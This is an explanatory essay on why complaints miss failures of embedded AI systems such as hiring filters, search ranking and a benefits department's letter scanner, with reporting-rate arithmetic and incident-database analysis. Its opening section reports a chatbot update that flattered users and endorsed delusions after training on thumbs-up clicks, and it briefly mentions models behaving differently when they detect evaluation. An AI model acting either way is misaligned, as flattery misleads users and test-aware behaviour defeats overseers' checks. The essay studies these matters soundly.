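# Detecting AI failures when the people affected do not know an AI is involved

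## What is the complaint signal, and when is an AI system invisible?

Organisations that run AI systems learn about many failures when people who get a bad answer or an unfair refusal notice it and complain. The information that reaches the organisation or a regulator in this way is the complaint signal. It takes little effort to collect and can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but it depends on people noticing that something went wrong. Much AI now works out of sight as an embedded model, which is a model inside another product or procedure, so people see its results but never deal with the model directly. An embedded model may order search results, filter job applications or sort a government department's post. When it errs, the person who loses out may have no reason to suspect that an AI was involved, or even that there was a mistake.

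### A fault that users caught

In April 2025 the complaint signal worked quickly on a highly visible AI system. Over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports of uncritical praise for almost any idea, and of support for delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see that the behaviour fell short. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy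 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up.

OpenAI openly acknowledged that its checks had missed the model's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run a model through prepared sets of test material, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while the company tracked their ratings and usage. Some in-house expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but nobody had flagged sycophancy specifically, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the model because the evaluation and A/B results were good. The sycophancy became clear after two days of ordinary use.

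OpenAI mentions user feedback alongside other "internal signals" and does not say which weighed more, so we cannot conclude that complaints alone led it to withdraw the update. Users' accounts of what the model had told them helped to expose the fault, but users' reactions had also helped to cause it. The update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so their clicks on single replies probably pushed the model towards flattery.

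Still, these users had nearly everything they needed to complain. They knew they were talking to an AI, could read and judge its words, and could learn from other people's posts that the same thing was happening elsewhere. A person affected by an embedded model may have none of this.

### Measuring a system after release

Complaints are one input to post-deployment monitoring, which *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines as any type of measurement, continuous or otherwise, after a system goes into at least partial working operation. This includes tracking, evaluation and data collection. The definition covers the system and the components that interact with it directly, but not wider measures such as economic trends. The report lists six categories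 of monitoring: functionality (does the system still work as intended?), operational (is the service consistent?), human factors (is the system transparent to people, and of high quality?), security (can it withstand attack and misuse?), compliance (does it meet the rules?) and large-scale impacts (does it promote human flourishing?).

Testing before release is not enough to detect these failures. Tests mostly take place in controlled settings, while real users bring situations that the tests did not cover. The same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. Some models can detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. After release, a system's inputs can change, as can the way those inputs relate to correct answers. This is called drift, and it can make earlier test results a poor guide to current performance. Rao and colleagues note that embedding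 a model in a larger workflow increases what needs monitoring, and that benchmarks, the field's standard test sets, do not currently measure models inside such workflows.

So operators fall back on what comes in from outside, and here a little arithmetic helps. The number of complaints is roughly the product of three quantities:

complaints ≈ exposure × failure rate × reporting rate

Exposure is the number of people or decisions for which a system could have caused harm. The failure rate is the fraction for which it did, and the reporting rate is the share of harmed people who report the harm. Suppose a system makes one decision about each of 100,000 people and harms 2 per cent of them. If one harmed person in 20 reports it, the operator receives 100 complaints, but if only one in 2,000 does, the operator receives one. A system that harms 20 per cent would also produce one complaint if one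 harmed person in 20,000 reported it. An operator who knows only the exposure and the number of complaints therefore cannot work out the failure rate.

Public collections of reports have the same weakness, because they depend on somebody noticing a problem first. An incident database is a public catalogue of events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, while a reporting database gathers individual people's reports about one system. An audit study avoids this weakness because it systematically tests a system's outputs or records for errors or unequal treatment. Operators can also run their own checks, but they often lack the ground truth, meaning the correct answer for a case, to compare with the output.

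### Who uses the system, and who bears its errors

The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system, and the operator is the organisation that uses it. In the EU AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the developer is a "provider" and the operator is a "deployer", while "operator" covers both, as well as importers and distributors. Under the Act, providers collect and review experience from use through a "post-market monitoring system". This arrangement is slightly awkward for an embedded model, because the provider is often a software supplier with no direct contact with the people whose cases its product handles.

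Two further roles matter more for complaints. The user works with the system for some purpose. The affected person's outcome depends on the system, whether or not they use it or know about it. NIST's *Appendix A*, which lists the parties involved in AI systems, separates these roles in much the same way and adds that affected individuals "do not necessarily interact" with the system. *Article 86* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), on the right to an explanation, also distinguishes the affected person from the deployer who takes the decision.

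ChatGPT's users are usually also the people it affects, so a feedback button reaches the people affected. With hiring software, the user is a recruiter and the affected person is an applicant, so a rating button in the recruiter's window measures whether recruiters like their shortlists. In a benefits office, the user is a caseworker, who may be satisfied with a tool that has failed a claimant. Operators in such settings can collect plenty of user feedback without hearing from anyone the system has harmed.

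### Search, filtering, scoring and routing

Embedded models commonly put items in order (search), control what gets through (filtering), assign a number that someone acts on (scoring), or send a case to a queue or team (routing). Many products combine several of these functions.

Search is perhaps the hardest to complain about. If the ranking model on a website for finding tradespeople misreads an electrician's listing and puts it on the sixth page, householders still see a first page full of competent electricians and are satisfied. The electrician notices only a quiet month, and she has no decision to appeal because nobody has refused her anything. This is still a wrongful rejection, which is a case that should have passed but that the system turned down, hid or ranked low.

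A filter at least produces a refusal, though often without an explanation. Suppose screening software marks an applicant down for a year's gap in her employment history, when she was ill. She receives a form rejection or hears nothing. A California lawsuit accuses Workday, which makes human resources software, of something similar. In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a claim that the software can weed out applicants on "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as employment gaps (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true. Workday calls them false and says its tools look only at job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. One plaintiff says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI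 bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). That many rejections is suggestive, but a crowded job market can also produce them.

A score puts another step between the software and the decision, because a person may still make the choice. Eightfold, another hiring software company, scores each candidate from zero to five for fit with a job. *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Kistler and Bhaumik, 2026) alleges that the company builds these scores partly from information that applicants never submitted, and that employers typically review only the highly ranked candidates. *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool* (Kulp, 2026) reports that Eightfold does not dispute the score but denies scraping social media, and says it uses data that candidates share intentionally or its customers provide. In April 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss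 the case, arguing that the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not cover software that analyses applicants' information for employers' internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026).

Suppose the profile behind an applicant's score omits her most relevant job, and she gets a two instead of the four she should have had. She receives a confirmation e-mail and perhaps, some weeks later, a polite refusal, but she never sees the score or the gap in the profile. This problem is older than AI. Kistler and Bhaumik cite a 1969 Senate report on credit files, which warned that a person who does not know that a report led to a rejection "has no opportunity to be confronted with the charges against him". In their own suit, they object largely to applicants being unable to see and correct the reports about them. Such a complaint can reach a court without anyone having shown that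 a particular score was wrong.

*Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), gives an unusually detailed public description of routing. It covers two tools at DWP, which pays state benefits. Together they scan about 25,000 letters a day, roughly everything that arrives by post except the department's own forms. The first tool looks for signs that the writer may be vulnerable, such as suicide risk or domestic abuse, and puts those letters on a daily list for trained staff. The second tool gives each remaining letter one of nine topic labels. The developers came mainly from the consultancy Accenture. DWP is the operator, its staff are the users, and the letter writers are the affected people.

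Suppose a letter gives a new address and mentions, near the end, that the writer can no longer cope. The scanner misses that sentence, the letter is labelled "change of address", and the writer gets an ordinary reply at ordinary speed. The scanner supplements DWP's existing casework, so a member of staff who reads the letter may still notice the sentence. Under appeals, DWP entered "N/A", on the ground that the output does not affect any benefit award. That may well be right, but the failure here is help that comes late or not at all, and an appeal against a benefit award would not uncover it.

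### Four things that can stay hidden

An AI system can be invisible to people in several ways, and each needs its own remedy. The simplest is that they do not know the system exists. Kulp wrote that AI decision-making in hiring still happens mostly without job seekers' knowledge, though how well the wider public recognises AI is a question for surveys. There have been few lawsuits over these tools, even though more than 80 per cent of US employers use them. Experts cited by Claims Journal suggest this may be because many applicants do not know when an employer is using AI, and because suing over new technology is complicated. People can also be unaware of a system that is publicly documented. Anyone can look up DWP's description of its letter scanner, but a person writing to the department about a benefit would have to think to look for it.

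Someone who knows about the model may still not know whether it made or shaped a particular decision. An applicant can read that a large company uses screening software and still not know whether the software or a recruiter rejected her. Even lawyers dispute this. Workday was sued in 2023, and three years later the company was still disputing that its tools make hiring decisions at all.

The error can also be hidden. A ChatGPT user could recognise the flattery by reading it, but a rejected job applicant sees only the outcome, and even a faultless system would reject most applicants to a popular job. To spot a mistake, she would need to see what the system had recorded about her and know what a sound assessment would have concluded.

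Unequal treatment is even harder to see from a single case. A hiring filter might pass 30 of every 100 qualified applicants under forty, but only 20 of every 100 equally qualified applicants over forty. Rejected applicants in both groups get the same letter, and if the employer has room for only some of the qualified candidates, no single rejection need be a mistake. The fault is the difference between the two pass rates, which only someone with the results for both groups can calculate. Rao and colleagues include this kind of harm among the problems they gathered from earlier research, describing it as spread over thousands of people and "potentially unobservable at the individual level".

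A system hidden from the public may be visible to staff. Recruiters see Eightfold's scores, and DWP's staff see the labels and the daily list. Staff can therefore report some errors on behalf of the people affected, but they are more likely to notice cases the system wrongly selected than cases it wrongly passed over. A recruiter who interviews a very weak candidate with a score of 4.8 has reason to doubt the score, but a strong candidate with a 1.5 does not get an interview that could reveal the error. DWP's analysts can spot a letter that does not belong on the daily list, but they can't question a letter that the scanner missed, because it is not on the list. DWP says that it keeps improving the scanner in response to feedback from its end users, but feedback from people who read the list seems likely to reduce false alarms more than missed letters. Before launch, the developers tested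 the model on at least fifteen synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters. Reviewers then checked the model's outputs manually each day in a controlled live setting, though DWP does not specify whether they also read the letters in which the scanner had found nothing.

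## What has to happen before a failure becomes a complaint?

A failure becomes a complaint only if the person harmed notices a bad outcome, sees it as an error, blames the system or its operator, knows where to report it, and thinks a report is worth the effort. Some people drop out at each step, and the reporting rate is the share who get through all five. Complaints must then pass through further filters before they are entered in an incident database.

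### Naming, blaming and claiming

The idea of such a chain comes from the study of legal disputes. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) argued that the field paid too much attention to courts and too little to the troubles that never reach one. It started from the "unperceived injurious experience", a harm the injured person does not know about. Its example was people living downwind of a nuclear test site who do not know they have cancer.

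"The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes: Naming, Blaming, Claiming" describes three changes that turn a harm into a claim. Naming means coming to see an experience as injurious. Blaming means holding someone else at fault and believing that something could be done. Claiming means taking the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy. Shipyard workers, for example, used to take trouble breathing for granted after ten years of installing insulation. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a ground for compensation only when they began to see the trouble as a problem.

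Felstiner and colleagues wrote that most harms drop out in these early stages, and they suspected that naming matters most. They explained that naming is hard to study because a researcher has to separate workers who are sick without knowing it from workers who are well, and asking about symptoms may change what the workers notice. Researchers can get around this without waiting for injured people to come forward. They can inspect records, such as loan documents, which can show which house buyers signed unfair contracts. They can also compare the number of people who know they are ill with the number that the exposure should have produced. If 30 per cent of a group should develop cancer and only 10 per cent know they are sick, about two-thirds of the sick do not know it.

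With AI systems, naming requires people to notice a rejection, which most can do, and then to recognize that it was a mistake, which few can. Claiming also requires two steps, finding the right place to report the mistake and making the effort to report it.

### What people notice

An early study of the first steps was about Facebook's News Feed, which showed users only some of their friends' posts. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois. Twenty-five of them (62.5 per cent) did not know that an algorithm chose which posts they saw. They believed that the feed showed everything their friends posted, and that if they missed something, they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

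The researchers then showed each participant two columns, one with all their friends' posts and one with the posts Facebook had displayed. Some found that friends they had thought were silent were posting regularly. A few had assumed a friend had left Facebook, and others that a friend was hiding posts from them because they were not close. These users had noticed that they weren't seeing a friend's posts but blamed themselves or the friend, so they saw no reason to complain to Facebook.

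Of the 15 participants who knew about the algorithm, 12 had inferred it by comparing how much they saw of different friends. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group also knew, and they could see how many people each post reached. Years on the site and number of friends made no noticeable difference. People apparently needed something to compare the output with, not just long exposure to it. A job applicant usually has little to compare, because she has only one application and one rejection.

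The sample was small, local and not random, and people may well know more about ranked feeds now. Gallup (2025) asked 3,975 US adults a broader question between 26 November and 4 December 2024. It found that 36 per cent said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, but 99 per cent reported using at least one of six common products that contain AI. Gallup described this as almost two-thirds of Americans not knowing that they use AI.

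The 64 per cent in press accounts is therefore the share of people who did not say they had used AI. Jones (2025), in *Most people don’t know they’re using AI in their everyday apps*, reported it correctly. Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they’re using AI* wrongly gave it as the share who did report using such products. Jones calls Telescope, Gallup's partner in the survey, an AI investor, while Tech Brew calls it a nonprofit foundation. Telescope says it "bets on products and people".

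"Unaware" may be a little strong. Someone who thinks of AI as chatbots could know that software plans the route in a map app and still answer no. The survey also covered products that people choose to use, so it is an imperfect guide to systems that organisations use on people.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. In it, 93 per cent had heard of driverless cars and 90 per cent of facial recognition in policing, but only 24 per cent had heard of AI that assesses how likely someone is to repay a loan, and 18 per cent of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. Lenders and benefits offices were already using these assessment tools, while driverless cars were not yet part of most people's lives. Awareness seems to follow media coverage more than exposure. Even the 18 per cent who had heard of AI in welfare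 assessments may not have known whether it had been used on their own claims.

In the same survey, 67 per cent of people said they had encountered some form of AI-related harm at least a few times. The most common kinds were false information, financial fraud and deepfakes, all of which people can see or discover. A survey of people's experiences cannot count a wrongful loan refusal if the applicant thought it was fair.

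*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar pattern for generative AI. Participants readily mentioned wrong, robotic or biased outputs but were much less aware of earlier failures, such as poor data collection or a release that did not make the model's limitations clear. One participant felt that AI is "non biased and fact based". A person who believes that may be less likely to see an automated refusal as an error.

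### Refusals that people can see

US health insurance provides unusually good figures on the later steps. A denial is explicit, the patient knows which company made it, and there is a formal way to appeal. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the national figures do not separate those decisions from others, so they mainly measure how people respond to a refusal they can see.

Insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for Affordable Care Act (ACA) plans, denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of them, roughly 3 in 1,000, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). For Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the government's traditional Medicare insurance, the available figures cover prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage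 Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counted 4.1 million full or partial denials, and patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of them. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures, which are for 2025 and cover the largest insurers.

| Type of denial | Year | Share appealed | Share of appeals that reversed the denial |
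|---|---|---|---|
| ACA marketplace claims | 2024 | under 1% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% (fully or partly) |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, largest insurers | 2025 | not given | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care prior authorisation, largest insurers | 2025 | not given | 47% |
| ACA marketplace prior authorisation, largest insurers | 2025 | not given | 43% |

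The 2025 figures don't include appeal rates because insurers were required to publish only percentages, and reporting the number of appeals was optional. The figures also cover fewer insurers and only non-urgent requests, so the drop from 80.7 to 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage may not reflect a real change.

The four-fifths success rate of appeals can't be assumed for patients who never appealed, since people probably appeal their strongest cases. Some reversals may also happen because the first request lacked a document, and some denied claims were duplicates, which nobody has reason to contest. But so many denials go unchallenged that even a small share of wrong ones would matter. In Medicare Advantage, appeals reversed about 380,000 denials in 2024, while about 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. If only one in ten of those would have been reversed on appeal, there would be nearly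 as many uncorrected mistakes as corrected ones.

Some people do not complain because they do not know they have a right to appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40 per cent of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51 per cent were unsure, and 9 per cent thought they had no such right. Among marketplace enrollees, only 34 per cent knew they had this right. Just one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

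The reversal rate also depends on how the appeal works. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in Medicaid managed care or the ACA marketplace. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this may encourage Medicare Advantage plans to review first appeals more carefully. If so, part of the gap in reversal rates between the programmes reflects how closely insurers re-examine denials rather than how often the original decisions were wrong.

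### Finding the form and filling it in

Even people who know they are dealing with an AI system can struggle to report a problem. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, worked with eBay to examine the feedback tools in 32 generative AI products. They found tools that were hard to locate, used unclear terms and were designed with little attention to what users would gain from responding. The study included only products that clearly labelled their use of generative AI and already asked for feedback, so their users were much better placed to report a problem than someone rejected by a model she has never heard of.

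Experts also have trouble reporting failures. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 specialists from 32 organisations. Many AI flaw researchers did not know about existing channels, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, or could not tell which channel suited a particular flaw. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53. Detailed reports are easier to act on, but short forms are easier to finish. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), which argues for collecting individuals' reports to evaluate AI systems, concedes that affected people may not submit any if reporting is burdensome or if they do not know they can.

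The best measurements of the whole chain come from medicine, where researchers can count harms independently and then check how many were reported to the authorities. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that did this for drug side effects. In the median study, 94 per cent of the side effects found by intensive data collection were missing from the official reporting system, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent. Even in 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85 per cent.

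Severity does not guarantee a report. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4 per cent of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme. But it also cites a single-centre Australian study in which 71.6 per cent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. The studies differ in too many ways to explain the gap, but they suggest that reporting rates can vary widely for similar harms. An operator would be unwise to assume that a rate measured elsewhere applies to its own system.

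Health professionals could have made many of the missing drug reports, but patients in many countries can now report side effects themselves. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviews 13 studies of why they often don't. Ten of the studies found that patients did not recognise a side effect, or did not know that they could report it or how, which the reviewers call ignorance. Six found that reporting seemed too much work, or that people put it off or forgot. Six found complacency, mostly a belief that only safe drugs reach the market. People may similarly trust an AI system that looks official.

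In all three studies that found a link between education and reporting, more educated people were more likely to report. If the same is true of complaints about AI systems, those complaints will under-represent some of the people least able to cope with a wrong decision. An operator who fixed only the faults people complained about could leave faults that affect them uncorrected.

### Errors that nobody has reason to report

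People have no reason to complain about an error in their favor, even if they suspect a mistake. This applies to an unqualified job applicant who gets an interview and to a patient whose health insurer makes a payment it should not have made. Patients do appeal wrongful denials. A qualified applicant who is rejected also has a reason to complain, but she cannot see the interview she would have had or the job that might have followed.

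Which failures operators notice affects how they adjust their systems. Recruiters meet the applicants a hiring filter wrongly favoured, but not those it wrongly rejected. An employer that tunes the filter to reduce the errors it can see will tend to make the filter stricter, and wrongful rejections may rise while recruiters become happier with their shortlists.

Mistakes that impose something on people are easier to detect than mistakes that withhold something. Scientific American's *The Harm That Data Do* describes Australia's "robo debt" scheme, which in 2016 began sending automated debt letters to people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme could average a person's fortnightly income over a year, which gave wrong results for people with irregular work. Recipients had a letter from a named department, and many could check it against their payslips if they had kept them. They set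 up a campaign to publish their stories, and a social service organisation reported that a quarter of the notices it had investigated were wrong. Even so, a judge did not rule the system unlawful until 2019. A person whose application was wrongly rejected by a filter has no such letter to check.

### A CV filter and a chatbot

Suppose a large employer's CV filter rejects 80,000 applications a year, 2,000 of them wrongly, and a chatbot fails 2,000 of its users. The table shows one way the reporting rates for these two sets of failures could differ. All the values in it are invented, and each is a share of the people who completed the previous step.

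| Step | Chatbot | CV filter |
|---|---|---|
| Notices a bad outcome | 50% | 50% |
| Sees it as an error | 50% | 5% |
| Blames the system or its operator | 100% | 10% |
| Knows where to report | 50% | 50% |
| Thinks it worth the effort | 40% | 40% |
| Reporting rate (all five multiplied) | 5% | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |

The systems differ only in the second and third steps, but the chatbot's operator can expect about 100 reports and the employer one.

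Suppose both organisations build a reporting page that everyone who wants to report can find, and both reporting rates double. The chatbot's operator gains 100 reports and the employer gains one. Felstiner and colleagues had a similar worry about legal reforms such as small claims courts and lower court fees. These help people who have already recognised an injury and blamed someone for it, so they may widen the gap between those people and everyone else. Telling applicants about the filter, as New York City requires for some hiring tools, is meant to address an earlier step.

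### When silence is evidence

The employer may not receive even that one complaint. If each of the 2,000 wronged applicants independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of reporting, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − 1/2,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.37

So in more than one year out of three, the employer hears nothing from anyone it has wronged. For the chatbot, the probability of receiving no complaints is 0.95^2,000, which is so close to zero that complete silence would mean either the 2,000 failures had not happened or the feedback button was broken.

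Silence about the filter is still weak evidence in its favour. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that the filter makes no wrongful rejections or that it makes 2,000 a year. If it makes none, there is no wronged applicant to complain. If it makes 2,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that no wronged applicant will complain that year. After a year without complaints, she should therefore lower her estimate of the chance that the filter is faulty from 50 per cent to about 27 per cent. If a faulty filter would make only 200 wrongful rejections a year, the chance of no complaints would be 90 per cent, and her estimate should fall only to 47.5 per cent.

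There is a handy rule for how much silence can exclude. The chance of hearing nothing falls to about 5 per cent when the expected number of complaints is three. With no complaints at all, an operator can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the number of failures is below

3 ÷ reporting rate

For the chatbot, this limit is 60 failures. For the CV filter, it is 6,000 wrongful rejections, or 7.5 per cent of all its rejections. If the reporting rate were 1 in 20,000, the limit would be 60,000, and the filter could go a year without complaints even if most of its rejections were wrong.

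An absence of complaints is therefore good evidence that failures are few when an unacceptable number would have produced well over three complaints and the operator has grounds for its estimate of the reporting rate. Those grounds have to come from outside the complaints, such as from an independent count of harms, as in the drug studies. A popular chatbot with a working feedback button can plausibly meet both conditions for faults that its users can recognise. An embedded model will often fail both, because few of the people harmed can identify the error and nobody knows what proportion can.

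The calculation also assumes that people decide separately whether to complain. In practice one person's public complaint may prompt others, as posts about ChatGPT's flattery probably did in April 2025. If complaints about the filter came only in batches of ten but still averaged one a year, about nine years in ten would have no complaints. The manager would then have even less reason to be reassured by a year without any.

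A few complaints can also mislead a manager. The filter correctly rejected 78,000 applicants, and some of them will feel wronged. If one in 20,000 of these applicants complains, the employer receives about four mistaken complaints a year alongside the one that is justified. A manager who investigates all five and finds that four have no basis could easily conclude that the filter works well.

### People who see many cases

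Lawyers, benefits advisers, unions and the operator's own staff can also report failures. They see many cases, so they may notice a pattern that no single affected person could. Outside advisers are a more promising source of reports than staff, because they meet the people who have lost out.

Scientific American describes a case in Arkansas, where nurses used to decide how many hours of home care the state would provide to people with severe disabilities. The state's Department of Human Services then introduced an algorithm to set the hours, based on a questionnaire that nurses helped people complete and entered into a computer. Seven people, six of whom had lost more than 30 per cent of their weekly hours, took the department to court with help from Legal Aid of Arkansas. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer there, examined information about the algorithm disclosed under a court order and found numerous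 problems with it and with how the department had introduced it. In May 2018 a judge ordered the department to stop using the algorithm. The department refused, the judge held it in contempt, and it stopped later that year.

So the objection is partly right. A legal aid office can help people through the later steps by working out who is responsible and pursuing the claim. If such an office handled hundreds of care cuts from one department and found no problems, that would be some evidence that the cuts were sound. But the people in Arkansas had already got through the first step on their own, because they knew how many hours of care they used to have and lived with the loss every day. Many were also likely to keep dealing with the same department, so they had a clear opponent. Even then, their lawyer needed a court order to examine how the algorithm worked.

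Rejected job applicants have no earlier outcome to compare with, and they may go to many different advisers or to none. In the invented example, one rejection in 40 is wrong, so a careers adviser with 40 clients rejected by the filter could expect one of them to have been rejected wrongly. To find that person, she would have to judge all 40 CVs against the jobs, because every client would have the same rejection letter.

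## What do AI incident databases record, and what do they miss?

A person whose complaint to an operator goes unresolved may tell a journalist, and if a story is published, it may be added to an AI incident database. Researchers, insurers and policymakers use these public databases to judge which harms from AI are growing. But the databases miss harms that nobody complains about, and some complaints never become entries.

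### How an incident becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID), inspired by the shared accident records that helped make flying safer, relies on volunteers. Anyone can submit a report of an alleged harm or near miss involving an AI system, and editors decide whether to accept it and which incident it belongs to. In *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of which came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors came across an article about an incident and sent it in.

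Editors of the AI Incident Database record the developer, the operator and the people harmed, and outside researchers can add their own labels. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes two labelling schemes. One separates observable harm, such as an injury, from harm that usually nobody can observe directly. The other classifies technical causes and marks which details are known and which are only likely. When the paper was written, the database held more than 750 incidents, and each scheme covered about 200 of them.

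The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), relies much more on software. A news intelligence platform supplies clusters of articles about AI-related events, and large language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated material. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. It processes news in four-day windows, so it may list the same event twice if a second article appears a week after the first.

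The third database is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. Like the AIID, it takes public submissions, mostly news and trade press reports, which editors review. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, write that the repository's classification of harms draws on more than 2,000 real incidents and covers harms to people who never dealt with the system directly.

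The three databases overlap, so adding up their totals would count some incidents more than once. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined all three as they stood in September 2026, removed AIM records in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from the AIM.

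### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into an incident database as a funnel with six filters. The harm must be detectable (detection), and someone must recognise it as an AI failure (attribution). Someone must make a record that survives (recording), and that record must reach a person who reports it (disclosure and reporting). The report must reach the database (capture), and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

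Losses compound from one filter to the next. If half of the harms that reached each filter passed it, only one in 64 would become an entry. The table compares a wrongful rejection by the CV filter imagined earlier with an incident that Allmendinger and colleagues describe, in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die.

| Filter | Chatbot's message to a student | Wrongful rejection by a CV filter |
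|---|---|---|
| Detection | The student can read the message | The applicant sees a rejection but not the error |
| Attribution | The student knows it came from a chatbot | She may not know that the filter exists |
| Recording | The student can save the conversation | Any score stays in the employer's files |
| Disclosure and reporting | The student can show it to a journalist | The employer has little reason to publish it |
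| Capture | Contributors can find the news stories | There is no story to find |
| Scope | The harm is plain | It would qualify if somebody could show the error |

An appendix to the classification paper ranks incidents by how likely they are to reach a database. The most likely are sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, and affect English-speaking people who have resources and speak up. Examples include fatal crashes of self-driving cars and shocking chatbot outputs. Bias cases that reach court and problems found in academic surveys have a moderate chance. Slow, diffuse harm to marginalised people has a low chance. The appendix gives the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue it, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named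 the pattern.

Most failures of embedded models are about as unlikely to be recorded as those of the credit-scoring model. A lawsuit can make a failure moderately likely to be recorded, as with the cases against Workday and Eightfold. Occasionally one gets into a database more easily. Allmendinger and colleagues describe changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 that cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Search is among the hardest kinds of system to complain about, but these outlets could presumably see their own traffic figures and were well placed to publicise the loss. The electrician on the sixth page of results has no comparable figures and no news outlet in which to publicise the problem.

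A participant in a NIST workshop on monitoring also said that incidents depend on news coverage. Many of the people whose job is to watch for incidents seem to depend on it too. Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 specialists in AI risk and safety, who described relying on news alerts, personal networks and occasional searches. In financial services, some compliance teams depended on news links that colleagues shared.

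### One entry for thousands of people

Rao and colleagues mention thinly spread harm that no single person may be able to observe, and Paeth and colleagues ask how an incident database should handle it. The AIID accepts such cases, including reports that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to users who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any single viewer was harmed, and the editors found cases like this among the hardest to analyse and compare with others.

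Even when people have clearly been harmed, it can be hard to decide what counts as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues could not determine exactly when the algorithm became part of the process, or when the harm ended. They could have treated each family as a separate incident, but the AIID has a single entry for the scandal, so a simple count gives it the same weight as one offensive machine translation.

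The AIID's editors have proposed treating a failure as a "variant" of a known incident if it has the same cause, involves the same system and does similar harm. This is sensible for a catalogue meant to prevent repeated mistakes, because a developer needs to learn of a fault only once. But it makes the number of entries a poor measure of how many people a system has harmed. A hiring filter that wrongly rejected 2,000 people might appear as one incident or not at all.

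### Why more entries need not mean more harm

The complaint arithmetic from earlier applies to databases too, with the share of harms that pass all six filters in place of the reporting rate:

entries ≈ exposure × harm per exposure × share recorded

If entries about hiring software triple in a year, employers may have used it on three times as many applicants, the software may have become three times as harmful, or journalists may have become three times as likely to report the harm. The software could even have become safer, because entries would also triple if employers used it on six times as many applicants and it harmed them at half the rate.

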